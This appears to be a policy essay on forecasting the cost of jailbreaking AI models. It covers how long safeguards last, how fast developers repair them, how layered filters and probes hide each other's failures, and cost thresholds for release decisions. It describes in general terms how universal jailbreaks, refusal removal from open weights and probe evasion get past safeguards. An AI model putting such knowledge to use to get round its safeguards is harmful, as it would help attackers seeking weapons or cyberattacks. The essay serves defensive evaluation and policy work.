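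These predictions describe how an attack will happen rather than how much it will cost, although the method an attacker uses does show which route they could afford. Nobody can check predictions about the first major attack until it happens, but forecasters of C can check theirs much sooner, because a tester can work out the cost of the cheapest route every few months.

### Which quantity is most predictable

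Quantity C is the most predictable of the three, at least for hacking. Its direction is clear, because nobody can take back a capable model once people have downloaded it. Its timing follows the open-weight lag, which has ranged from about four to ten months in tests of hacking since 2025. These figures come from so few models that a forecaster should use a wider range. A 90% interval for the time between the first closed model with a capability and a cheap route to that capability might run from 1 to 18 months. The lower end allows for a rival company releasing an equally capable but poorly protected model soon afterwards, and the upper end allows for sudden jumps like the one on Zero Energy. The interval should be wider still for biology, where nobody has published a comparable lag.

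The price at the end of that period is less certain than the timing. The earlier example put one long cyberattack with an open-weight model at about $250, including removing the model's refusals. But the price of running such an attack ranged from about $1 to more than $200, depending on the model and how it was hosted, so a reasonable interval is a factor of ten either way, from $25 to $2,500.

Quantity A is easy to predict where the safeguard is already weak. Removing the refusal training from a downloaded model costs a few dollars and will probably never cost much more. For a safeguard that no one has yet broken, such as filtered training data, a forecaster can do little more than estimate the probability that someone will break it by a certain date. That probability should not be small, because attackers have consistently undone earlier attempts to make open-weight models resist tampering.

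Quantity B is the hardest to predict, since even its direction is uncertain. In the survival example, the estimate from three breaks was uncertain by a factor of almost four either way, even before any change in attacks or safeguards. Over a year, such changes could easily multiply or divide the cost by ten, and costs already differ that much between two providers. If the two sources of error are independent, they combine to a factor of about 14 either way, so a best guess of 20 hours would have a range of about 1.4 to 280 hours. The forecaster should separately give the probability that testers will stop without finding a jailbreak, because that result would show only that the cost is above the hours they spent.

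## What a claim that a safeguard will last should say

Nobody can predict with much confidence what next year's best safeguard will cost to break. A developer knows more about a safeguard it has already built, but its testers measure only strength, the cost of breaking the safeguard on the day of the test. They don't measure durability, which is how long that cost stays above a stated level. Suppose one safeguard takes a specialist 100 hours to break and its developer never repairs it, while another takes 20 hours and its developer blocks each new jailbreak within a day. The first is stronger, but once somebody breaks it, the jailbreak works for as long as the model stays in service.

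### The parts of a complete claim

A claim about durability is a forecast, so it needs the same precision as a forecasting question. A complete one might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | The model and its filters as configured on 1 January 2027 |
| Domain | Biological misuse |
| What counts as a break | A universal jailbreak that gets accurate answers to at least 75% of a fixed set of requests |
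| Attacker profile | A specialist with ordinary accounts and no inside information |
| Budget | 200 hours of work and $10,000 of queries |
| Kinds of attack | Hand-written prompts, long conversations and automated search, but no fine-tuning |
| Period | Until 31 March 2027 |
| Confidence | The testers are 95% confident that such an attacker has at most a 10% chance of success |
| What voids the claim | A loosened filter, a new feature such as web browsing, or a published attack that gets past similar filters |

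The domain matters because the same model can take hours to jailbreak in one domain and minutes in another, as Davies found. Few public claims state a budget, but *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* does, estimating $14,000 for the two strongest models.

Even the model version can be unclear. In August 2026 OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, but its coding agent Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July versions under the same names. Developers and researchers also disagree about what counts as a break. Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that Anthropic examined one researcher's supposed jailbreak of Fable 5 and rejected it, saying that some of the answers came from a different model and the rest contained only general information that was already public.

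### Three claims from 2026

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it announced that an external bug bounty on the cyber safeguards had produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours. That statement specifies the domain, the amount of effort and the type of jailbreak. It omits how skilled the bounty hunters were, how they divided the hours, how long the result should hold and what would invalidate it.

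SC Media reports that within a few hours, AISI got the launch version of Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days, AISI could also get it to take malicious actions over several steps, but not to complete a long attack. AISI warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because the test was short and the testers had to adapt their methods to long tasks.

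Three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government restricted access to it because Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) concluded that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". Anthropic classed the bypass as minor. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technique got the model to identify some vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Every other model Anthropic tested could write the same code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

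Both descriptions fit the original claim, which covered only universal jailbreaks. But a reader could easily have taken "no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours" to mean that nobody would get past the safeguards in the first week.

OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its cyber jailbreak tests, while Sol refused 59%. The share that got through fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI also retested Astra with jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and attacked it with the company's latest automated tools.

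These figures leave out the attacker's budget and the period covered. An attacker with enough time would drop the methods that fail and build on the ones behind the remaining 8.5%. Safeguards can also be stronger than those on the developer's previous model and still be weak. In July OpenAI had described the GPT-5.6 safeguards as "our most robust yet", although AISI had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing up to the launch.

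For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". "Critical" is the highest of five levels on the draft severity scale that Anthropic published in the summer, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. If "critical" has the same meaning here, the claim could be true even if someone had found a jailbreak rated "high". The strength of the claim also depends on how hard people looked, and the sentence doesn't include how many hours they spent looking.

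### What 1,000 hours without a break can support

Suppose that testers spend 1,000 expert hours on a safeguard without breaking it, that every hour has the same chance of success, and that attackers are as skilled as the testers. By the rule of three, the testers can be 95% confident that fewer than three breaks occur per thousand hours. The safeguard's expected life is then at least about 333 hours of attack. How long that lasts on the calendar depends on the number of attackers:

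| Attackers giving one hour a week each | Time until they have spent 333 hours |
|---|---|
| 10 | 33 weeks |
| 100 | 23 days |
| 1,000 | 2.3 days |
| 10,000 | 5.6 hours |

This is a lower bound, and the safeguard may last much longer. To make a best guess, we can assume that all success rates were equally likely before the test. The chance that a safeguard which survived T hours of attack will survive another x hours is then T/(T + x). A safeguard that has survived 1,000 hours has a 75% chance of surviving another 333 and a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000. If a thousand attackers each spend an hour a week on it, that adds up to 52,000 hours in a year, which it has about a 2% chance of surviving.

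By the same calculation, testers would have to work for 156,000 hours without breaking the safeguard to support an expected life of at least a year against those thousand attackers. That is 78 years of full-time work for one specialist. The more modest claim in the table of parts, a 10% chance of success for one specialist with 200 hours, would require about 5,700 hours of testing without a break in the safeguard.

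The chance of success isn't constant, because attackers learn. Suppose a jailbreak takes one person 40 hours to invent. A thousand people who each spend an hour a week on it and share nothing will need about 40 weeks, but they might succeed in the first week if they share what they learn on a forum.

The risk can also jump. If a safeguard would last ten weeks on average at a constant risk, but after four weeks somebody publishes a technique that makes every hour of attack ten times as productive, its average life falls to about four weeks. A test run before the technique was published could not have measured this higher risk unless the testers had thought of the technique themselves.

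Differences in skill can change the result just as much. Suppose a specialist achieves in one hour what takes an ordinary attacker 20 (an invented ratio). A thousand ordinary attackers who each spend an hour a week then do the equivalent of 50 specialist hours a week, and a safeguard that takes 333 specialist hours to break lasts almost seven weeks. If five specialists join them full time, they add 200 hours a week, and the safeguard lasts nine days. For a developer worried about capable groups, the number of specialists trying to break the safeguard matters more than the number of ordinary attackers.

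The same ratio weakens a claim based on bounty hunting. If most of the people who together spent 1,000 hours attacking Fable 5 were ordinary participants, their effort was equivalent to about 50 specialist hours, which supports an expected life of only about 17 specialist hours. AISI's partial success within two days would then be unsurprising.

### Repair

No affordable test can show that a safeguard will last a year against many attackers, so a claim that it will has to rest on maintenance. Anthropic takes this approach with Fable 5. It thinks universal jailbreaks are probably impossible to prevent completely, and it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop them "before they are used at scale".

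If a safeguard holds for m days on average before someone breaks it, and the developer then takes r days to repair it, it is broken r/(m + r) of the time. If m is 30 days, the safeguard is broken 9% of the time when repairs take three days and 38% when they take 18. Halving the repair time therefore helps about as much as doubling the time it takes to find a jailbreak. The repair time has to include the days before the developer learns of the jailbreak, and these may make up most of it if the attacker is careful.

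Monitoring shortens those days. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and models of similar capability for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. If an attack took several months, most of its records would be deleted before it ended. Account bans also slow attackers down. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as high-risk, which makes their next attempt harder even if they aren't banned.

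Few developers publish their repair times. The best-documented case is Fable 5, which Anthropic suspended for everyone on 12 June because it couldn't check users' nationality quickly enough to comply with the government's order. By 30 June, 18 days later, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and it restored access the next day. Those 18 days included negotiations with the government, so the technical work may have taken less time. Users weren't exposed during the suspension because the model was unavailable.

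The new filter also blocks more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging. The repair targeted one technique, so, like the repairs to GPT-5.6, it may have added little to the time needed to find the next jailbreak.

One of the researchers writing in AI Frontiers emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the jailbreak produced instructions for a chemical weapon. By August 2026 he had received only an automated reply. Google directs people to report jailbreaks through the feedback buttons in its products, which have no place to describe the jailbreak method, and argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term effort. The researchers dispute this because some defences let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

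Reporting rules can also leave other companies' models exposed. A jailbreak often works on several developers' models, but the confidentiality agreements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes don't clearly allow a researcher to warn the others. AI Frontiers proposes an independent clearinghouse that would notify every affected developer at once and keep the method secret for a limited time while they fix their models. It would also publish how long each model took to fix, which is the figure r that a durability claim needs. Software security has had a similar body, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models to CERT.

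### Changes after release

Developers also change safeguards for reasons unrelated to any reported jailbreak. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 records that the company replaced a safeguard against using the model to build competing AI systems within two days of launch.

The best evidence on such changes comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) contains 398 biology questions that a model should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 that it should answer. The researchers asked each model every question ten times, without a jailbreak. They tested 52 models in the spring and retested four of them on 2 July.

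| Model | Refused in May | Refused on 2 July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

The drop for GPT-5.5 is equivalent to the model answering about 60 more of the 398 questions. Those questions no longer required a jailbreak. However, a developer may have loosened a filter on purpose, because about a third of the 398 questions concern research that SecureBio itself would open to verified scientists. The test also counts inaccurate answers. It can therefore show that a safeguard has changed, but not how much harder or easier the model has become to jailbreak.

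SecureBio now repeats the test regularly. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7's refusal rate fell from 88.5% in early October to about 80% a month later. Between 29 October and 5 November, Claude Opus 5.5 went from answering 37.3% of harmless questions to answering 56.7%, while still refusing about 99% of the dangerous ones. Both changes came from the companies' outer filters, not from the models.

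Anthropic had loosened Fable 5's filters more openly. At launch, they blocked almost all biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, announced a retrained filter that cut biology-related blocks by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new filter still generally reacts to harmful and dual-use requests, but the announcement does not report any hours of jailbreak testing.

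The results for Opus 5.5 suggest that a more precise filter can block fewer harmless questions without letting through more of the dangerous ones. But the topics that Anthropic reopened also give attackers more ways to disguise a request. The hours that testers spent on the old filter therefore don't support a claim about the new one.

### How one layer can hide the loss of another

A test of the whole system can miss a serious change inside it. SecureBio found an example in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026. One of SecureBio's tests measures whether a model will help someone evade the screening that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. According to the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with the outer biology filters switched off refused only 2.1% of these requests, while earlier pre-release models tested in the same way had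 refused all of them.

SecureBio reported this to OpenAI on 30 October and received updated variants on 6 November. With the filters off, the updated model refused every request. The variants with all their safeguards refused every request both before and after the repair, because the filters blocked the requests, so somebody who tested only those variants would have seen no difference.

The lost layer would have mattered as soon as someone got past the filters. Suppose the filters miss one disguised request in 100 and the model itself refuses 99 of every 100 that reach it. If the layers fail independently, one disguised request in 10,000 gets an answer. If the model's refusal rate falls to 2.1%, about one in 102 does. An attacker who keeps trying would then need about a hundredth as many attempts, although direct requests would still fail. Customers in a verified-user programme that removes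 the filters would not need a jailbreak.

The failure of one layer can also disable the next. To detect cyberattacks on Fable 5, a small program called a probe first checks the model's internal activity on all traffic. It passes only suspicious conversations to a larger classifier, which helps decide whether to block them. An attacker who gets past the probe never encounters the classifier. Someone who tested only the classifier could therefore find it as strong as ever while a weakened probe let attacks through.

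Outside testers usually can't switch off a safeguard's layers. They can record whether a refusal came from the filters or from the model. Marshall and colleagues did this to trace the improvement in Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the outer filters produced none of the refusals in May and almost all of them in July. But once a filter blocks a request, an outsider can't see whether the model would also have refused it. A durability claim should therefore include results for each layer with the others disabled, and the developer has to supply those results or give testers the access needed to produce them.

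### Expiry dates and triggers

A developer could put an expiry date on its claim, based on the hours of testing and an estimate, from its logs, of how much time attackers spend. Suppose testers spend 6,000 hours without breaking the safeguard, which supports an expected life of at least 2,000 hours of attack. If attackers spend 250 hours a week, they will reach 2,000 hours in eight weeks. But at the highest break rate consistent with the test, there is a 63% chance that the safeguard will have failed by then. To limit that chance to about 10%, the claim would have to expire after six days.

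Expiry dates based on testing alone would thus come too soon to be practical, so the claim should rely mostly on triggers, which are events that require a new test. The hypothetical safety case by Clymer and colleagues could include one. If a new jailbreak lowered the estimated effort of an attack enough to push the modelled risk above the developer's limit, the argument for keeping the model in service would not hold until the developer repaired the safeguard.

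Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using against power grids or banks. Severity ratings can fall with time, as in the Log4Shell example, but they can also rise. A technique rated "low" could deserve a higher rating if it also worked on a more capable model, so developers should rate known techniques again when they release a new model.

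SecureBio's questions cost less to run than jailbreak tests and could be used to decide when new jailbreak tests are needed. Claude Opus 4.8's refusal rate changed by only 0.1 points between runs, so a drop of five points would probably indicate a real change in the safeguards. A rule that required new jailbreak tests after such a drop would have applied to GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.7. It would have missed the loosened filter on Opus 5.5, which showed up only in the answers to harmless questions, and the missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra, which showed up only with the filters off. Catching those would require two more triggers: a sharp rise in the share of harmless questions answered, and a drop in any single layer's score.

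## Using a cost forecast to decide on release

A developer that has finished a model must decide whether to release it and in what form. A forecast of attack costs can enter that decision through a release threshold, a condition that must hold before people get access. One possible rule is to release a model in a given form only if the forecast cost of an attack stays above what the relevant attacker would spend, with a margin, until the next review. In symbols:

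C(t) ≥ M × S, for every date t from the release until T

Here C(t) is the forecast cost of an attack on date t, S is what the attacker would spend, M is the margin and T is the date of the next review.

### The terms of the rule

The form of a release is the kind of access it gives. The same model can meet the rule when released as a service for vetted customers but not when released as a public download, so the developer has to apply the rule to each form separately.

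The cost C(t) covers finding a jailbreak and using it as often as the harmful project requires. The estimate of C(t) should come from the low end of the forecast range, because the true cost will fall below a best guess about half the time.

The attacker's spending S is usually much less than his whole budget, since a weapon also requires materials and equipment. S also depends on his alternatives. A group that could hire a willing expert for $10,000 has little reason to spend $50,000 getting the same help from a model.

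The margin M allows for the chance that an attacker gets lucky and succeeds for less than the expected cost. As in the calculation for FAR.AI's lower bound, an attacker who spends a tenth of the expected cost has about a 10% chance of success. In general, an attacker who spends 1/M of the expected cost has a chance of 1 − e^(−1/M), which falls to about 1% for a margin of 100. If N attackers each spend that much and search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − e^(−N/M), so the margin has to grow in proportion to N to keep that chance the same.

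The review date T helps only if the developer can still act on that date, for example by repairing the safeguard or withdrawing the model.

### A hosted model

Suppose a company wants to offer the public a model that could help with a biological weapon. The company worries about a small group that includes a biology graduate and would pay for 80 hours of a jailbreak specialist's time. At $60 an hour, plus $200 for queries, S is $5,000. With a margin of 10, the cost of an attack has to stay above $50,000.

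The company's testers put the low end of today's cost at $60,000, or about 1,000 specialist hours. They expect it to halve every six months if nobody repairs the safeguard. All these figures are invented.

| Time until the next review | Forecast cost on that date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $53,500 | Pass |
| 3 months | $42,400 | Fail |
| 6 months | $30,000 | Fail |

The company can release the model if it reviews the safeguard every month. The cost of an attack would fall below $50,000 after about seven weeks, so the company must raise it again or restrict access by then.

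The result also depends on how many groups are trying. With five such groups, the chance that at least one finds a jailbreak rises from 10% to 39%. Keeping it near 10% would require a margin of about 50 and an attack cost of $250,000, which this safeguard doesn't reach. However, a jailbreak is only one step towards a weapon. If few of the groups could carry out the laboratory work even with the model's help, the company could justify a smaller margin.

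### An open-weight model

Nobody can take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so T has no end. Ordinary refusal training fails the rule immediately, because removing it costs a few hundred dollars at most.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data gives better protection. Suppose restoring the missing knowledge costs $100,000 at first and the cost halves each year. It reaches the $50,000 threshold after one year and falls below the $5,000 that the group would spend after a little over four years. Starting at $1 million would delay both dates by only about three years, and a cost that keeps falling towards zero eventually drops below any threshold.

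In practice, the horizon can still end, because this model adds little danger once another offers the same capability just as cheaply. For hacking, the range suggested earlier was 1 to 18 months between the first closed model with a capability and a cheap route to it. A developer that can't correct a mistake should plan for the full 18. The cost of breaking its safeguard would then have to start at about $141,000 to stay above $50,000 throughout, so the $100,000 safeguard fails. If the developer hosts the model for six months before releasing the weights, and the forecast hasn't changed by then, only 12 months remain and the safeguard just passes.

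### When another model already offers the capability

The harm a release adds depends on how many attackers gain a capability they could not afford before. Suppose 100 groups would pay at least $250 for the capability, 20 of them at least $5,000, and two of them $50,000.

| Cheapest existing route | Cost of attacking the new model | Groups that gain access |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | 2 |
| None | $250 | 100 |
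| $5,000 | $250 | 80 |
| $250 | $250 | 0 |

Anthropic used this kind of argument for Claude Fable 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on 12 June 2026, the company said its safeguards made the model's risks comparable to those of models already on the market.

OpenAI's safety policy includes a similar allowance. Fortune (2025) reports that the company "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Decoder reports a further condition, that overall risk must not increase.

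The obvious objection is that every developer could justify a weak safeguard by pointing to the developer with the weakest. Suppose ten companies have models with the capability in the table. The first to release one with a $250 safeguard gives 100 groups access to that capability. The other nine can then release theirs with equally weak safeguards and truthfully say that they have given no additional groups access. OpenAI's condition doesn't prevent this, because each of the nine releases satisfies it. Afterwards, no company can reduce the danger by fixing only its own model, because attackers can still cheaply break the safeguards on the other nine. By this reasoning, every other developer could cite FAR.AI's $58 price for a universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5 as an excuse not to guard the same capabilities.

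A stricter version of the rule would count only routes that already exist and that nobody can close. A company can repair a weak hosted model next month, so that model's present weakness shouldn't justify another developer's permanent release of weights. The developer would also have to show that the other model can do the same task about as well. The open-weight developer in the example couldn't rely on a rival's future release, so its model would fail even after the six-month delay. Developers could release weights only if the model's capabilities are already cheap to obtain or society can withstand them. The stricter version prevents each release from justifying the next, though people who favour open models will find it too strict.

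### How current rules treat attack cost

Company policies mostly describe the attacker in words and leave out the price.

| Rule | Attacker | Budget | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026), version 3.0 of its policy, as announced | People with "relatively modest resources and expertise" | No sum or number of hours | Risk reports every three to six months |
| OpenAI's framework, as applied to GPT-5.6 | Novices and experts in biology; anyone from small groups to mid-tier states in hacking | "Considerable time and effort" | None |
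| Anthropic's draft jailbreak scale | Novices and experts, without a full profile | None | The day of the assessment |
| FAR.AI's Minimal Standard | Anyone using public techniques and cheap automation | None | None, though FAR.AI will revise the standard |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in 2023 as a set of if-then commitments, under which a model that reached a certain capability had to have certain safeguards. An earlier version described the attackers in more detail. Anthropic was concerned about models helping people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that the company's safeguards met the standard it had set for such models.

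Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic explains that one company might be unable to provide some protections in the old policy, such as those against the most capable states. It also describes having trouble with thresholds because models passed most of the quick biology tests. The company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. A cost threshold would pose the same problem whenever the forecast range included costs both above and below it.

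An early version of the company's policy also included a margin, a sixfold "scaling buffer" to allow for growth in a model's abilities between tests. Anthropic (2026) says its methods could not predict such a buffer with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. Forecasts of attack costs are based on less data, so a developer should expect the same difficulty with M.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids releasing a model with "High" capability until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) applies the framework to one model. The attackers it describes for hacking include moderately skilled people with few resources who attack poorly defended systems at random. The safeguards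 are supposed to make such an attacker spend "considerable time and effort" to discover a universal jailbreak, a phrase that could mean 20 hours or 2,000.

According to the system card, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which would cost about $1.4 million at the $2 an hour assumed earlier. The best jailbreak it found barely reduced the model's hacking ability. With the blocking off, the model solved 83.0% of test tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the blocking on, the attack succeeded on 10% of tasks at first and on none after repairs. AISI's specialists often needed only hours, so the $1.4 million should not be read as an estimate of what an attacker must spend.

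Google DeepMind adopted a framework broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of the first version, according to Anthropic.

Anthropic's draft severity scale rates a jailbreak after somebody has found it. Anthropic adds up scores for four properties, and reviewers may raise the total but not lower it. The closest thing to a budget in the scale is the lowest discoverability score, which goes to a technique that takes months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps secret. The scale can still support a release decision because, as in the Log4Shell example, it doesn't count help that attackers can already get elsewhere.

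FAR.AI's Minimal Standard is easier to use as a release condition, because a developer can test whether a model meets it. The standard requires that no known or easily discovered jailbreak built from its listed techniques reliably produces usable help with weapons of mass casualty or cyberattacks. In July, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 would have failed. Timm and colleagues don't claim that a model that passes is secure. Like the leaderboard, the standard leaves out adaptive attacks, which a well-funded attacker would probably use. A government could reasonably refuse to allow the public release of a hosted model that fails, but it would need other evidence before relying on one that passes.

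### The access restrictions of 2026

The US government limited access to three leading models in June 2026. It ordered the limits on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and requested the limits on GPT-5.6.

The 12 June order, which followed the Amazon researchers' report, was an export control barring foreign nationals from using either Anthropic model. According to Anthropic, the letter contained no specific security concern, and officials described only a possible narrow jailbreak. Anthropic also found that weaker models could identify the same software flaws. If so, the technique gave attackers almost nothing new. The technique might still have been a warning, since a filter that misses one disguised request may miss a more dangerous one. Most of the public evidence about it comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing it down.

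The jailbreak also doesn't explain the order's scope. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic had given it only to selected partners for defensive work, so a way around Fable 5's filters didn't make Mythos 5 more dangerous. An American could also use the jailbreak as easily as a foreigner. The order makes more sense as an attempt to keep a powerful capability from foreign users, but the government didn't publish that reasoning.

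Two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of approved partners. A source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said this was because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and the administration wanted to be sure that the safeguards were adequate. About 20 companies got access on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), and the public got access on 9 July.

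The evidence for the first reason is mixed. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the strongest version, was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a test of writing exploits while using about a third as much output. But it also cites tests by the security company Irregular, in which Sol was only equal to or slightly better than GPT-5.5 at offensive hacking. The public could already use GPT-5.5, so Irregular's results suggest that Sol added little to the hacking capability already available.

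The second reason was better supported, because AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks until the launch. But the restriction ended while AISI still expected to find more. The government's testing centre had examined the model by then, but nobody published the level of protection the model had to reach.

In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) quote critics who describe an improvised licensing system with no published criteria and no appeal. A White House official rejects that description in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that companies alone decide when to release their models and that "no such permission is required or granted". A published cost threshold would at least have let outsiders check whether the government treated the two companies alike.

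### Whether ten hours matter

Many safeguards take an expert hours to break. Some AI safety researchers consider about ten hours a trivial barrier. Building a biological weapon might take a group thousands of hours, so ten more would hardly delay them. At $60 an hour, ten hours of work costs $600. Under the decision rule with a margin of 10, that is enough only against someone who would spend at most $60.

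The other side replies that the people a safeguard stops are mostly not experts. A novice may need far longer than ten hours or never succeed. OpenAI's threat model for biology also assumes that an attacker needs repeated help with problems that come up along the way, so frequent refusals and bans would create "meaningful friction". For hacking, OpenAI argues that an attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and that the attacker's cost grows exponentially if each exchange needs its own jailbreak. That overstates the effect if the attacker can retry, because the cost then grows only in proportion to the number of exchanges. The chance of getting through without a single failure does shrink exponentially. With a 90% chance of success per exchange, it is about 0.5% after 50 exchanges. A universal jailbreak removes most of this difficulty.

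An attacker searching for a jailbreak also risks detection. If each blocked request had a one in a thousand chance of leading to an investigation, 1,000 blocked requests would give a 63% chance of at least one investigation. An expert who had practised on another model and had only 50 requests blocked would face a 5% chance.

The two sides disagree mainly about how closely the ability to find a jailbreak goes with the ability to carry out the rest of a harmful project. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model, 50 of them could carry out the rest of the project with its help, and 100 could find a ten-hour jailbreak. If the two abilities are unrelated, about five people have both, and the safeguard stops about 45 of the 50. If all 50 could also find the jailbreak, the safeguard stops none of them. It also stops very few once somebody publishes the jailbreak, so the delay it provides depends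 on how long the first people to find one keep it to themselves.

A controlled trial could measure how much moderate barriers matter. Researchers would give people of varied skill a harmless task that the filters treat as forbidden, and randomly assign them the internet alone, a guarded model or the same model without safeguards. Participants would have several weeks, a cash incentive and permission to look for public jailbreaks. The barriers would matter little if people with the guarded model did nearly as well as those with the unguarded one, and a great deal if they did no better than those with only the internet. The trial would have to be quick. Anthropic says the results of a large laboratory trial it supported were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared before such studies finished.

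Company logs could supply the rest of the evidence, such as how many people give up after a refusal and how many return under another name. One company can't see who moves to a competitor, so several would have to compare records.

Until such evidence exists, the weight a developer gives a ten-hour barrier should depend on the attacker profile. The developer can reasonably count the barrier as protection against people who act alone and have no experience with jailbreaks, but should assume that an organised group includes someone who can find a jailbreak or knows where to buy one.

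### What strict thresholds cost legitimate users

A developer can raise the cost of attack by blocking more requests, but nearly all the requests it blocks will be harmless. Suppose one request in 100,000 is malicious. A filter that blocks 1% of harmless requests then blocks 1,000 of them for every malicious request it receives. If a wider safety margin makes the filter block 3% of harmless requests instead of 1%, it might catch 95% of malicious requests instead of 90%. In that case, it blocks about 40,000 more harmless requests for each additional malicious one it catches.

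Anthropic accepted a trade of this kind when it gave Fable 5 a wider margin than any earlier model. Until the company can better recognise legitimate users, the filters block penetration testing and exploit development, which security professionals do every day. They also block a large share of requests that Anthropic considers low-risk, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. The Decoder reports that users had complained that the model was too restrictive even before the June repair added more false alarms.

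OpenAI moved the other way in biology. In tests of the models without their filters, GPT-5.5 refused 8.3% of harmless requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 1.1%. The share of unsafe answers to the most dangerous requests rose from 4.2% to 5.7%. Whether this is a good trade-off depends on how many of the unsafe answers the outer filters catch and how much those answers would be worth to an attacker.

Blocking defenders also harms security. If the model is better at finding and repairing flaws than at exploiting them, as OpenAI says of GPT-5.6, each month of restricted access leaves in place flaws that defenders could have fixed. A threshold based only on attackers would leave out this harm.

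### Staged and verified access

Staged and verified access let a developer apply different thresholds to different users. Anthropic did this by releasing Mythos 5 to selected partners and Fable 5 to the public. OpenAI gives vetted security researchers and life-science organisations more permissive settings, but still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous requests.

For a verified form, C(t) should measure the cost of the cheapest way to get in, such as using a stolen identity or recruiting an insider, because the price of a jailbreak on the public service is a poor guide to that cost. Verification also favours large institutions. An honest independent researcher, or an honest small firm in a country where the company can't easily check identities, may still fail verification.

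A staged release gives the developer time to find mistakes while few people have the model. OpenAI used the GPT-5.6 preview partly to learn whether legitimate users could work normally. But 20 trusted companies have little reason to attack the safeguards, so two weeks without a jailbreak would be almost no evidence of what a jailbreak costs. Red-teamers have to provide that evidence by testing the safeguards during the preview. The developer of an open-weight model should have it before publishing the weights, because they can't be taken back.

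### Gaming a published target

Once a rule attaches consequences to the measured cost of an attack, companies have reason to raise that figure by the easiest means. Under FAR.AI's formula, a company could double it by doubling its price per query. It could also hire less skilled testers, require a jailbreak to work on 95% of requests before counting it as universal, or raise a lower-bound estimate by continuing a test that finds nothing.

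Developers can also train against the test. The standard that Timm and colleagues propose lists families of techniques so that developers can defend against them, which is useful as long as the defences also work on unfamiliar attacks. A regulator could check this by keeping some techniques secret and comparing how often public and secret attacks succeed. If public attacks succeeded 1% of the time and comparable secret ones 20% of the time, the defences would mostly be specific to the public techniques.

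Publishing the target also informs attackers. If a model is certified to cost at least $50,000 to break, a group with $100,000 can infer that it can probably afford the attempt, and everyone else can use a list of failed models to decide where to start. A regulator could publish the attacker profile, the method and whether each model passed, and share the exact prices only with the developers and outside auditors. Independent testers should choose the attacks and set prices for labour and queries that are the same for every company, so that a developer can't pass by charging its customers more.
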